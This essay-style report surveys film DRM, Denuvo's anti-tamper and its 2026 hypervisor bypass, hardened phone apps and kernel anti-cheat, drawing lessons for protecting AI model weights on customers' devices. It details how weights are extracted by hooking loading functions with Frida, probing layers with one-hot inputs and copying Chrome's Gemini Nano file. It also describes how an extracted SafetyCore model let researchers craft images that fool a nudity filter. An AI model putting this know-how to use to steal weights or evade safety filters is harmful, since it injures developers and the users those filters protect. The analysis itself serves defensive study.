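Google now replaces the Widevine module in desktop browsers fairly often. *DRM Announcements*, published by Axinom, which sells licensing services, lists dates on which all older versions stopped working: December 2022, October 2024, April 2025 and January 2026. In September 2025 Chrome also stopped storing licences for offline viewing, so a desktop browser has to contact a server for each film. A developer can't require this contact for a model that is supposed to work offline.

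Researchers have still found new attacks. *Narrowbeer* (Roudot and Sabt, 2025) showed that one Widevine licence could be replayed on different desktop computers, a flaw that newer versions fix. In *Defective by Design* (2026), Roudot and Sabt intercepted the module's output to the browser after decryption. The audio is still compressed at that point, so the copy is exact. The same is true of the video under a common configuration, and otherwise an attacker can recompress the decoded frames with negligible loss. The attack works on Windows and Linux, and changing the hidden keys frequently would not stop it.

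The industry has responded mainly by relying more on hardware. According to Axinom's *Hardware-backed DRM in Chrome on Windows*, Chrome began to support PlayReady's hardware level, SL3000, in version 142, though only on Windows 11 machines with suitable chips. But in 2025 somebody posted SL3000 certificates on GitHub, and Red Hot Cyber took Microsoft's takedown notice as confirmation that they were genuine.

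Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues (2026), in *Now Playing in Plaintext*, captured sound from SL3000 and Widevine L1 without any keys. They ran the operating system on a hypervisor, software that controls the system's access to hardware, and copied the decrypted sound on its way to the audio hardware. The attack doesn't work on video, which stays protected until it is sent to the screen. The researchers reported the problem in September 2025 and were still waiting for the vendors' response in June 2026.

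### Filming the screen and copying the answers

Each of Buchanan's five points of attack has a rough counterpart for a model on a customer's device:

| What the attacker gets at | From a film | From a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The final output | A camera recording | Answers for training a new model |
| A more detailed output | A recording of the video signal | The probabilities behind each word |
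| Decrypted data in memory | An exact copy of the stream | An exact copy of the weights |
| The content key | The means to decrypt the film anywhere | The means to decrypt the weights anywhere |
| The device's identity | Keys to other films | Keys to later models |

Distillation is like filming the screen. Neither requires a key or gives an exact copy. Encryption can't prevent either, because the customer has paid to see the film or read the answers.

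But distillation takes much more work than filming a screen, which captures an entire film in two hours. The thief has to choose prompts, collect a great many answers and pay for training. Because the answers cover only the prompts the thief sent, the resulting model may do well on similar prompts and badly on others. Its weights will also differ from the original's. So even if distillation is always possible, a developer has a reason to protect the weights, especially if the thief can't afford to train a good imitation.

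To get an exact copy, the attacker needs either the key or the decrypted data in memory. When ordinary software does the decryption, model weights are easier to capture from memory than a film is. A player decrypts each scene as it comes up and can then discard it, but a model needs its weights again for every token, so an attacker who misses some of them can try again with another prompt.

Secure hardware could reverse that advantage: against a model that ran entirely inside it, the attack by Ruytenberg and colleagues would record only answers.

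## Game anti-tamper: how Denuvo works and how it was beaten

A game is a program, so its publisher can build protection into the game itself, unlike a film, which is data that a player only has to decrypt and show. Programmers call this anti-tamper. The best-known example is Denuvo, made by an Austrian company of the same name, which the security firm Irdeto owns. Publishers have put it in big-budget PC games since 2014, mainly to protect the first weeks of sales. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* cites a University of North Carolina study that links an early crack to about 20% less revenue.

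### What Denuvo adds to a game

Denuvo works alongside the DRM of the store that sold the game, such as Steam. The store's DRM checks that the customer bought the game, and Denuvo makes it hard to alter the program to skip that check.

The first time a customer starts the game, it sends details of the computer's hardware, known as a fingerprint, to a Denuvo server. The server returns a licence token that works only with that fingerprint, so the game won't run if someone copies it and the token to another computer. Denuvo also limits how many computers a customer can activate, and the game has to contact the server again from time to time.

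The code that handles all this would be easy to find in an ordinary program. Antipov explains in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* that Denuvo disguises it by translating selected functions of the game into an instruction set of its own. The processor can't run these instructions, so the game includes a small interpreter, called a virtual machine, that reads each one and carries it out. An attacker's usual analysis tools can't decode them either, so the attacker has to work out what each instruction does, then write a tool to translate them back. The instruction set can change with the next game or version of Denuvo, and then much of that work has to be redone.

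Denuvo also scatters its checks throughout the game, including in the menu, when a level loads, during a fight and just before a cutscene. Other checks look for debuggers, altered code and suspicious delays.

### Why removing one check doesn't free the game

A simple licence check returns yes or no, and an attacker can defeat it by changing the program to continue either way. Denuvo's checks instead produce values that the game needs.

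Suppose a game sets a character's jump height to 20. The protected version could store 57 and subtract a value calculated from the licence token and the hardware fingerprint. On the customer's computer that value is 37, so the character jumps normally. If an attacker deletes the calculation, the game displays no warning that the copy is illegal, but the character jumps to 57 and the level no longer works.

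Denuvo chains such steps together. According to Antipov, one check calculates a value, another uses it as a key, a third decrypts some code, and a fourth compares the result with the expected value. Removing any step can crash the game several minutes later, in code with no obvious connection to the change. The attacker then has to trace the crash to its cause, fix it, and keep playing until the next one. Copying the whole program out of memory doesn't help much, because Denuvo decrypts some functions just before they run and hides them again afterwards.

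A cracker who has bought the game can watch it run properly and see the correct values. The hard part is finding every place that needs one of those values. A finished crack may not remove all of Denuvo. DSOGaming points out that Denuvo's code can still run in the background, though its checks can no longer stop the game.

Each game protected by Denuvo needed its own crack, but one crack of a game worked for everyone who wanted it. By the standard of Biddle and colleagues, Denuvo was therefore fairly strong at limiting a crack to one game but weak at limiting it to one customer.

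### Twelve years of cracks

Tom's Hardware gives a rough history of how long the protection lasted, which the table extends with events from 2026.

| Period | How long protection held | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | About a month | Denuvo was new |
| 2016 to 2017 | About a year and a half | An upgrade; the main crackers nearly gave up |
| 2017 | Less than a day for some games | Crackers caught up |
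| 2018 | Weeks or months | Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation |
| 2019 | Shorter again | Crackers defeated the new layer |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked | More upgrades, and only two active crackers |
| Early 2026 | Hours, or no time at all | The hypervisor bypass |

In 2014, even a month without a crack was almost unheard of, and a moderately skilled person could get past a typical disc check in an afternoon. But Denuvo's protection didn't get steadily better or worse. Each upgrade delayed crackers for a period that was hard to predict. In October 2017, *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (Schneier, 2017) reported same-day cracks. One reader replied that a single day of protection was commercially useless.

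Very few people cracked Denuvo. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018) credited much, if not most, of the work to one person, Voksi, who had a personal grudge against the technology. Bulgarian police arrested Voksi that same month after Irdeto gave them its findings, according to Irdeto's statement in TechPowerUp's *Thinking Outside the DRM* (2018). Other crackers still beat the new version in 2019. From 2020, the only people known to be cracking current versions were Empress and later voices38, who both worked alone and slowly.

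### Answering the checks from below

In December 2025 a collective called MKDev published a demonstration of a Denuvo bypass on the game *Persona 5 Royal* and explained how it worked. It was a bypass rather than a crack because it left Denuvo in place and gave its checks false information.

Denuvo runs as an ordinary program, which has the least privilege of any software on the processor. The Windows kernel has more, and a hypervisor, which runs beneath Windows, has more still. A program has to issue a request to get the processor model or the time a step took, and it has to rely on the result. A hypervisor can intercept that request and return a different result.

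If the checks receive the correct answers, the calculations give the correct values, those values unlock the correct code, and the game runs as it would for a paying customer. Denuvo's designers made the checks depend on one another so that an attacker would have to understand them all. The bypass removes that need because the checks still run and produce the correct results. The attacker has to deal with only a few sources of information instead of thousands of places in the game.

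Better obfuscation of the game wouldn't help, because a hardware fingerprint is an input like any other, and the machine's owner controls the inputs.

To use the bypass, people had to switch off important Windows security features and give an anonymous group's software almost complete control of their computers. An administrator of the forum that distributed the bypasses warned that a flaw in this software could give an intruder undetectable access, as TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) reports. The bypass also ran badly on many Intel processors at first. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games for easier download, initially refused to handle these releases but agreed after the developers dropped one of the more dangerous requirements.

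### The collapse of 2026

*Resident Evil Requiem* came out on 27 February 2026. Tom's Hardware says a bypass was available in one hour, while other outlets say a few hours. A bypass for *Crimson Desert* was available on the day of its release, and one for *Pragmata* two days before its official launch, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*.

Older games were also cracked or bypassed, including *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, which had stayed protected for a long time. Kotaku's *Hackers have bypassed Denuvo DRM in every game* reports that on 27 April a public list of Denuvo games not yet cracked or bypassed reached zero. The list left out virtual-reality games and games that need a constant connection to a server, so the several headlines claiming that every Denuvo game had been beaten were slightly too broad.

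Irdeto had said in March that it was preparing updated versions for the affected games. It promised not to slow the games down and ruled out moving Denuvo beneath Windows to counter the bypass. It could still try less direct methods, such as looking for signs of an unfamiliar hypervisor or measuring the small delays a hypervisor causes. KiriGiri, a developer of the bypass, argued that Denuvo could never detect it properly because the bypass runs below Windows and Denuvo runs above. KiriGiri was not neutral, but the argument is good as long as every measurement passes through the hypervisor.

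In late April, the publisher 2K reportedly began requiring several of its games, including *NBA 2K26*, to get a new token every 14 days from a server, which the attacker doesn't control. Insider Gaming quotes a claim that the bypass can't imitate these tokens. The drawback is that a customer who is offline for more than 14 days can't play a game they have paid for.

It is hard to tell how well the countermeasures worked. TechSpot noted that one spring release, the *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, took a few days to bypass instead of a few hours. Later, PlayGround.ru's *Вышли новые версии гипервизор-обхода Denuvo для Assassin's Creed Shadows и Crimson Desert* reported new versions of the bypass for those two games, running on both AMD and Intel processors. Both games were already out when Irdeto made its promise, so the report is stronger evidence that the bypass survived than that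 it still worked on the newest releases. Stopping the bypass alone would not have been enough for Irdeto to win back the weeks of protection it had lost.

Voices38 was still making traditional cracks, which don't require users to weaken Windows. *Requiem* took about a month and a half to crack and *Pragmata* a month. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that the protection on *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* was defeated almost as soon as the game appeared on Steam. In early September voices38 released five cracks in about 24 hours. Notebookcheck reports that another cracker, 0xZeOn, who had just returned, cracked a sixth game over the same two days. Most of the six were older games, so the pace shows how fast voices38 could now work through a backlog but is little evidence of how long a new game's protection would last.

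### Denuvo goes to court

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it relied on a section of US law that forbids people to get around digital locks and lets anyone harmed by a violation sue. It asked for damages and for an order covering all games, including future ones. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, knew of no earlier case in which Denuvo had sued a cracker in a US court.

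The suit led DenuvOwO, the group behind more than 60 of the hypervisor releases, to disband within two weeks, although the group was not a target. A member confirmed the decision. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, also relays a forum user's guess that the releases contain the source code of the bypass, in which case others could continue the work fairly easily.

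Voices38 was less worried, and wrote on Reddit: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal." Denuvo didn't know who this was. In October a judge let it demand account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company that runs Steam. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, describes what came back:

- Discord had a record of a deleted user, with no email address, phone number or IP address.
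- Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing.
- Valve supplied records for seven accounts, with seven email addresses, differing billing names, and billing and login data pointing to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States.

Someone had marked one of the Steam accounts as deleted on the day the judge approved the demands. According to *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026), Denuvo asked in late November for more time, until 15 March. Voices38 had released another crack, of *Phantom Blade Zero*, a few days earlier. Denuvo now hopes to learn more from email providers, internet providers and cryptocurrency payments.

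### Class breaks

Denuvo's five good years up to November 2025 showed only how well it resisted people who took games apart one at a time. Someone looking at that record might reasonably have expected a sixth good year, but it contained almost no information about an attack that didn't require taking each game apart.

Such an attack is a class break, because it works on every product of a kind. Denuvo varied its virtual machine from game to game, so what a cracker learned from one was of limited use on the next. But all the games relied on information from the computer about itself, and the bypass exploited that reliance, so it worked despite the differences between their virtual machines.

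Class breaks also make years of successful protection much less reassuring. If attackers have to crack fifty games separately, some will be cracked and others will survive, so a publisher can plan around the average. If the games share a weakness, the average could be the same, but all fifty may survive for years and then be cracked within a few weeks. Older games already on sale are exposed too, because customers already have the files.

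An AI developer may face the same pattern even if every phone has its own key and obfuscation, because the phones still share an operating system or a chip.

### How many people are able to attack

Between 2020 and 2025, Denuvo's code was hard to crack, and hardly anyone was cracking it. These two facts are difficult to separate because harder code reduces the number of people who can break it. Tom's Hardware describes cracking as work that requires technical skill, stubbornness and a lot of free time, usually without pay. Still, a shortage of crackers protects games largely regardless of how strong the protection on any one game is.

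Suppose publishers release 30 protected games a year, and the only active cracker needs a month for each. After a year, the cracker has broken 12 games. The other 18 look secure, but any one of them would have been broken if the cracker had chosen it first. A second equally fast cracker would leave only six games unbroken without finding any new weakness. Better tools would have the same effect.

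Protection that depends on a shortage of skilled crackers is fragile. It can disappear when one person returns from a break, and a developer can't reliably count the skilled people who stay quiet. It also helps the least attractive products most. Crackers may ignore a minor game for years, but they would start on the best AI model ever shipped to customers right away. A company or government that wanted the model could also hire crackers, which nobody did for *Far Cry 5*.

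### Why weights are harder to protect than a game

Weights can't carry the kind of checks that Denuvo puts into a game, because they are numbers that the processor never executes. The developer can put any number of checks into the inference program that reads the weights, but a thief can use a different program.

A game cracker has to keep the publisher's code, because the code is most of what players want, so the cracker must remove each check without damaging the game around it. Someone who steals a model can instead discard the developer's entire app, including its obfuscation and licence checks, and load the weights into another inference program. Such programs are free for common kinds of model, and for an unusual design, someone only has to write one once.

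A developer could try to imitate the jumping example by storing the weights in scrambled form and making the correction depend on a licence token, so that the model would give nonsense on the wrong device. But an attacker with a licensed device can observe the correction, apply it once to the whole file and save the result, which is an ordinary set of weights with no trace of the check. In a game, the attacker would have to repeat this for many small calculations, each with its own purpose.

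A language model also has few surprises for someone trying to understand it. Most of its work consists of one well-known operation. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a table of weights W:

y = Wx

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where W is its matrix of weights. If the attacker can choose x, and sets its first number to 1 and the rest to 0, then y is the first column of W. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column. The attacker can therefore recover all the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs in 4,096 runs, however confusing the code is. The developer can make this harder by scrambling each layer's inputs and outputs, much as white-box cryptography does with its tables. No comparable attack works on Denuvo's virtualised functions, because a cracker doesn't know in advance what they are meant to calculate.

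Mistakes also matter less when stealing a model than when cracking a game. One wrong value can crash a game, perhaps hours in, so a cracker has to test much of the game. Apple stores Core Advanced at about two bits per parameter, which suggests that models tolerate small errors in their weights. A thief can check a copy by sending it prompts and comparing its answers with the original's.

A hypervisor would be more useful against a model than against a Denuvo game. Antipov notes that a hypervisor can observe memory as well as change the answers a program receives. It would expose the weights of a model that runs in ordinary memory, rather than the fragments of code that appear briefly in a Denuvo game.

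Every player who uses the hypervisor bypass has to accept its risks on their own computer, which put many people off. A model thief needs to take those risks only once, on a machine bought for the purpose, and everyone after that receives a normal file. The main software defense left to a developer is to make the app around the weights difficult to get into, so that the first thief has trouble reaching them.

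## Hardened apps and the AI models taken out of them

Many phone apps contain small AI models that recognise faces, read bank cards or filter pictures. The companies that train these models don't want competitors to copy them for free, and banks don't want fraudsters to study the models that check customers' identities. App makers therefore harden their apps, which means making them difficult to take apart or to observe while they run.

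Phones give app developers a better starting point than PCs do. Android and iOS keep each app's private files and memory away from other apps, and normally from the phone's owner too. But the owners of many Android phones can gain full administrative control by rooting them, and an attacker needs only one such phone. Anyone can also download an app's installation package and unpack it on a computer.

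### Hiding the file

The easiest way to hide a model is to give its file an unusual name. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked 100 apps with AI models by hand in *Mind Your Weight(s)* and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention. But the file's contents can still identify it as a model. Files for LiteRT, Google's inference program for phones (formerly TensorFlow Lite), have the letters TFL3 near the beginning. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) lists similar marks for other common formats.

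A developer can remove these marks by inventing a new format, or by converting the model into program code so that there is no separate model file. The app must then contain everything needed to interpret the result, and an attacker can study that. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called REDLC that turns a compiled program back into a model the attacker can train further.

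Encryption hides a model's contents completely while the file is in storage, and decryption is fast. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, decrypted a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds. They also cite earlier work that found the key in the same package as the encrypted model. Some apps keep the model out of the package by downloading it when they need it. If the app loads the download straight into memory, the model never reaches the phone's storage either.

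These measures stop someone who only searches through files, but not someone who can watch the app run. Most apps rely on one of a few standard inference programs, because making such a program fast on many kinds of chip takes a lot of work. These programs need a decrypted model, so the app has to decrypt it and pass it to a loading function. Most of these programs are open source, so an attacker can look up the function's name and what it receives. The attacker can then wait for the app to decrypt the model instead of trying to break the cipher.

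### Reading the model as it loads

Attackers usually do this with dynamic instrumentation, which means attaching a tool to a running program to watch or change what it does. Frida, a popular free tool, inserts the attacker's code at the start of a chosen function. On a rooted phone, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker tells Frida to intercept the function that loads models.
2. The app decrypts its model and calls the function, giving the model's location in memory.
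3. The attacker's code runs first and copies the model to a file.
4. The loading function then runs as usual, and the app works normally.

Sun and colleagues chose a moment even easier to find. Their tool intercepts the standard function that apps call to free a block of memory, because a model in that block is complete and decrypted by then. It skips blocks that are too small and searches the others for words such as "conv1" and "relu", which label common parts of neural networks. If the model's format is unknown, the tool looks for a block the same size as the encrypted file, since programmers usually reserve that much space for the decrypted copy.

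Extra layers of encryption didn't help. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. The tool still found them in memory, because the app had to remove every layer before it could use the models.

App makers can try to prevent instrumentation. They obfuscate the code that decrypts and loads the model to make that code harder to find. They add root checks, which look for altered system settings and for files that rooting tools install. Like Denuvo, they also check for debuggers and suspicious delays, and they look for traces of Frida. If the app detects any of these signs, it can refuse to decrypt the model.

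On a rooted phone, however, these checks have the same weakness as Denuvo's, because the attacker controls the system they rely on. For example, rooting tools can hide their files from chosen apps. An attacker can also use Frida to make a check always return "not rooted", or delete the check and reinstall the altered app.

### Asking the hardware instead

A root check runs on the phone, where the attacker can change its result. With attestation, a server receives a signed statement about the phone and decides whether it passes. The server can then refuse to send the model, or its decryption key, to a phone that fails.

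Google's service for this, Play Integrity, reports whether the app is the version that Google Play distributed and whether the phone appears to be a genuine Android device with an intact system. Apple's App Attest concentrates on the app. The iPhone's secure hardware creates a key, Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine device and a genuine copy of the app, and the app uses the key to sign its requests to the server. A jailbroken iPhone (the equivalent of a rooted Android phone) may still have genuine hardware and a genuine app, so App Attest does not reliably detect jailbreaking.

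If ordinary software collects the information for an attestation statement, a rooted system can falsify it. Hardware-backed attestation is stronger because it begins before the operating system runs. An Android phone's startup code checks the system's signature and passes the result to a secure part of the processor. It also reports whether the owner has unlocked the startup code, which is usually necessary before rooting a phone. The secure hardware signs this information with a private key that the operating system can't read. A rooted system can withhold the statement, but any change to it would make the signature invalid.

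This protection depends on the signing keys staying secret. Phone makers have often put the same key in a large batch of phones so that it couldn't identify an individual phone, and Android's compatibility rules suggest 100,000 phones per key. If somebody extracts or leaks such a key, a rooted phone can use it to sign a statement that it isn't rooted. Hobbyists share leaked keys and software that automates the signing. Google can revoke a key once it learns of the leak, but this doesn't remove the model from phones that have already received it. Newer Android phones limit the damage by getting their own temporary keys from Google.

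Hardware-backed attestation also mostly describes how the phone started. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the system after startup can control a phone that still passes the check, and copy the model from ordinary memory. If the model is supposed to work offline, the phone may have to pass only once.

### How many apps protect their models

*A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how often app makers take even the simplest of these precautions. In 2018, the researchers downloaded the 500 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories and searched these 16,500 apps for traces of known inference programs. They found 211 apps that used deep learning. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of the models the researchers found and encrypted 19.2%.

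Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found models in 1,468 of them. They identified encrypted files by measuring how random the contents looked. An encrypted file scores almost 8 bits per byte, the maximum, while ordinary model files typically score between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) didn't encrypt their models. Protection was least common on Google Play, where 26% of apps with models protected them, compared with 66% in the larger Chinese store.

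Nayan and colleagues repeated the search on about 210,000 Android packages released since 2020. These contained 16,500 models, but only about 3,000 distinct ones, because many apps used the same model. The team could extract 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, directly from the packages. The success rate had risen over the four years, even though researchers had published many warnings and defences by then.

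The three teams sampled different stores and counted different things, so their figures don't form a trend. Leaving a model unencrypted also doesn't always expose a secret. Huang and colleagues describe studies that matched models in apps to very similar public ones, which anyone could have downloaded. But some developers left models unprotected despite having good reason to protect them.

### SafetyCore and the quantization formula

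Google was one of those developers. Its Android service SafetyCore, introduced in November 2024, lets apps check pictures for nudity without sending them off the phone. Google Messages uses it to blur such pictures and warn the user. Guyomard and colleagues, who work at the firm Skyld AI, searched the files SafetyCore had downloaded to a Pixel 6 and found the model by the letters TFL3, without needing to decrypt anything or use Frida.

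They did have to deal with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save space and computing time. It can look like a form of protection, because the standard tools for attacking a model can't work directly with the rounded numbers. The most common method divides each weight w by a scale s, adds an offset z (called the zero point) and rounds the result to a whole number:

w_q = round(w/s + z)

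It also cuts off values outside the permitted range, such as −128 to 127 for 8-bit numbers. Anyone who has s and z can approximately reverse the calculation:

w ≈ s(w_q − z)

Suppose s is 0.02, z is 3 and the original weight is 0.513. Dividing by 0.02 gives 25.65, adding 3 gives 28.65, and rounding gives 29. The thief calculates 0.02 × (29 − 3) = 0.52, which is off by 0.007. The error is at most half the scale, or 0.01 here, unless the weight was outside the permitted range. The developer can't keep s and z secret by leaving them out, because the inference program needs them to produce the right answers.

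The thief's copy works about as well as the model customers use. Rounding destroys information, so the thief can't recover the exact weights from training, but the customers don't have those either. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between SafetyCore's quantized model and their reconstruction.

The reconstruction let the researchers calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's scores. They altered three harmless pictures in ways that people would hardly notice, and Google Messages blurred all three. The same method can stop the filter from recognising explicit pictures, though they chose not to publish an example. Every Android device uses the same model, so pictures prepared with one extracted copy should fool the filter on other people's phones too. The developer of a model like this has to worry about people finding inputs that fool it, as well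 as people copying it.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Chrome stores a much larger model, Gemini Nano, as an ordinary file called weights.bin, so extracting it only requires copying the file from a folder. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, a 2024 post on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the file's location on Windows and the code for a simple web page that runs the model with MediaPipe, one of Google's public software libraries. Other users, including wave-on-discord in *gemini-nano* and oongaboongahacker in *Gemini-Nano / weights.bin*, uploaded the 1.78 GB file itself.

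A thief can run Gemini Nano with the same program Chrome uses, rather than write one, because Google offers that program to developers (*On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*).

The copies from 2024 are now out of date. Kerns reports that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space to install the current models. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, the browser checks for a new version whenever it starts. For some features it also downloads a small set of extra weights that adapt the model to one task. Anyone with Chrome can copy each new file in the same way.

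When the file drew wide attention in May 2026, people complained about disk space and consent, not theft. PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* objected that Chrome installed the model without asking and downloaded it again if users deleted it. Google replied in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) that users can turn the model off and that it helps detect scams. A scammer could therefore use a copy of the model to test a fraudulent page in private, much as Guyomard and colleagues tested their pictures.

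Google apparently didn't try to hide the model, so we can learn little from this case about how well hardening works. Google may not have thought a small model was worth much effort to keep secret, since it gives away similar ones under the name Gemma.

### Apple's safety filters

Apple encrypted the files that define what its on-device models filter. A developer known as BlueFalconHD extracted the key by attaching Apple's own debugger to the Mac program that reads the files, then published decrypted copies and the decryption scripts on GitHub in July 2025.

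The files contained words, phrases and patterns for the system to reject, remove or replace. They held no model weights, but the method would work just as well on weights if an ordinary program on the Mac decrypted them in the same way.

### What hardening does achieve

Hardening stops people who can unpack an app but don't know how to analyse a running program, and it slows down people who do. Sun and colleagues tried their memory tool on 82 apps that appeared to contain encrypted models, but they got the AI feature to run in only 29. Some apps blocked instrumentation, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region. The tool extracted models from 18 of the 29. Because apps share models, those extractions affected 347 apps.

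Nayan and colleagues later tried the same tool on ten encrypted models and didn't get a single complete, usable one. They met the same obstacles, and the tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. This is good evidence that hardening makes it difficult to collect models from many apps with a general tool. It is weaker evidence that hardening would stop a thief who wants one particular model, because that thief can open a bank account and spend weeks on a single app.

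Newer tools automate more of the work. DeMistify finds the parts of an app that prepare the input and run the model, so that an attacker can reuse them along with the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeMistify could reuse models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps. Many of those apps may not have encrypted their models, so the figure doesn't show how often DeMistify would succeed against a hardened app.

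Researchers have also developed stronger defences. DynaMO, described by Huang and colleagues, changes the weights and links pairs of operations in the model so that the correct values appear only when both operations run. With DynaMO, an attack recovered 52.52% of the weights instead of 98.76%, but the model needed 28.1% more memory. MMGuard makes a model give wrong answers unless it has a key derived from the app's signature. It worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start time. But the app calculates the key on the phone, where an attacker can watch the calculation.

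An attacker may not need to extract a model if the app maker leaves the licence for it unprotected. Many app makers buy their face-recognition models from specialist companies, whose software checks for a licence before it decrypts the model. Sun and colleagues found that app makers often left the licence file unprotected in the app package. In 60 cases, different companies' apps used the same licence, and one licence turned up in the apps of 12 companies. The team suspected that many of these uses were illegal. An offline licence of this kind cost between $50,000 and $200,000 a year.

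The team also contacted 12 major companies whose models it had extracted, and five replied. One hadn't known its models could leak. Another expected that malicious users might eventually get some of a model's data, but not in a usable form. A third was waiting for hardware that could keep its models encrypted.

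## Kernel-level anti-cheat on the player's own machine

Attackers can feed false information to the checks in a hardened app because they control the operating system beneath it. Makers of competitive online games have the same problem with cheats, and many have responded by putting their own code into the operating system's kernel. This anti-cheat software tries to stop players from reading or changing a game's memory while it runs. An AI developer would want the same protection for decrypted weights.

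The two most common cheats in online shooting games are aimbots and wallhacks. An aimbot aims the player's weapon automatically. A wallhack reads the positions of hidden opponents from the game's memory and shows them on the screen. The game has to keep those positions on the player's computer so that it can draw an opponent the moment one comes into view.

### Why game makers moved into the kernel

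The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls all memory, and ordinary programs must rely on it to find out what else is running. A cheat inside the kernel can falsify that information, so an anti-cheat that runs as an ordinary program does not detect the cheat. In *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* (2026), Phillip Koskinas gives this as the reason most competitive games now install a driver, a program that runs inside the kernel. Koskinas leads anti-cheat work at Riot Games, which makes *Valorant* and *League of Legends*.

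For nearly six years, Riot Games tried to protect *League* without a kernel driver, relying on Packman, software that makes a game's code harder to analyse. Riot conceded that cheaters had beaten Packman, and in 2024 it moved *League* to Vanguard, the kernel driver it had built for *Valorant*.

Windows gives anti-cheat companies an advantage because it normally loads only drivers with an approved signature, which these companies can get openly and cheat sellers generally can't. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anti-Cheat* that sellers also need a product that thousands of customers can install on an ordinary copy of Windows, which rules out a specially modified operating system. The anti-cheat should therefore win if Windows protected its kernel perfectly and the games had no flaws, but the researchers found cheats on sale for all 11 games they studied.

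### What the driver does

For its first six years Vanguard loaded whenever the computer started, even if the player didn't open a Riot game that day. Most other kernel anti-cheats run only while the game does, according to PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off*. Loading early is useful because a cheat that loads before the anti-cheat can hide from it or tamper with it.

Once loaded, the driver blocks other programs from accessing the game's memory and searches the kernel for code that doesn't belong to any signed driver. It also blocks drivers with known security flaws, because a cheat can use those flaws to get unsigned code into the kernel. It reads serial numbers from the computer's parts, so that the company can recognise the machine again, and sends what it finds to a server. When BattlEye, a widely used anti-cheat, receives a suspicious report, its server may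 send more scanning code to the player's computer and wait for the results before any ban.

*Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) describes two more elaborate techniques in Vanguard. One hides part of the game's memory. Every Windows program has a map that translates the addresses it uses into locations in physical memory. Vanguard keeps a second map for *Valorant* and switches to it only while an approved part of the game is running. A program that reads the game's memory through the ordinary map won't find enemy positions.

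Vanguard's other technique is to block code from running in the areas of kernel memory where cheats tend to put theirs. If code there tries to run, the processor raises an error, which Vanguard intercepts. To do this, Vanguard has to alter a part of the kernel that a Windows feature called PatchGuard protects, so it disables PatchGuard.

Hiding memory in this way could protect weights from other programs on a computer, but not from an owner who controls the kernel or something beneath it.

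### From ordinary programs to cameras

As defences improved, cheat developers moved their cheats to places the anti-cheat couldn't inspect. Cheats that run as ordinary programs and load code into the game now account for less than about 10% of the matches affected by cheating in Riot's PC games, because Vanguard prevents them or detects them quickly.

Kernel cheats remain the most popular kind. Koskinas says cheaters can choose from hundreds of flawed but properly signed drivers, many of which Microsoft can't block without disabling customers' devices. Anti-cheat companies can be stricter, because a player who objects can choose not to play. Collins and colleagues looked at four flawed drivers that criminals had used in attacks unrelated to games, and several anti-cheats blocked all four.

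Some cheats load before Windows and switch off its protections as it starts. Secure Boot counters them by having the computer's firmware, the software built into its motherboard, check the signature on the startup code before running it. *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* both required it at launch in 2025. Riot requires it for *Valorant* on Windows 11 but not for *League*, and Koskinas reports that early-loading cheats are more popular on *League*. This is some evidence that the requirement works, though it may only move cheaters to another method.

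A cheat can use a hypervisor to run beneath Windows, as the Denuvo bypass did. Anti-cheats look for signs of such a hypervisor and refuse to start the game if they find any, and Koskinas thinks hiding one from them is extremely difficult. Anti-cheats are also better placed than Denuvo was, because an online game can require virtualization-based security (VBS), in which Microsoft's own hypervisor runs beneath Windows and protects parts of the kernel. The server can turn away anyone who has switched VBS off. Collins and colleagues still expect hypervisors to be the next battleground.

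Cheat makers next moved the cheat to a second computer, where no anti-cheat is running. The cheater installs an expansion card in the gaming computer that copies the game's memory to the second one. The card reads memory without going through the processor, using direct memory access (DMA), which ordinary network and sound cards also use. Anti-cheats first looked for suspicious cards, so makers of cheat hardware disguised theirs as ordinary devices. Anti-cheats then checked whether a supposed network card behaved like one. A better defence is the IOMMU, a part of the computer that restricts which areas of memory each device can reach.

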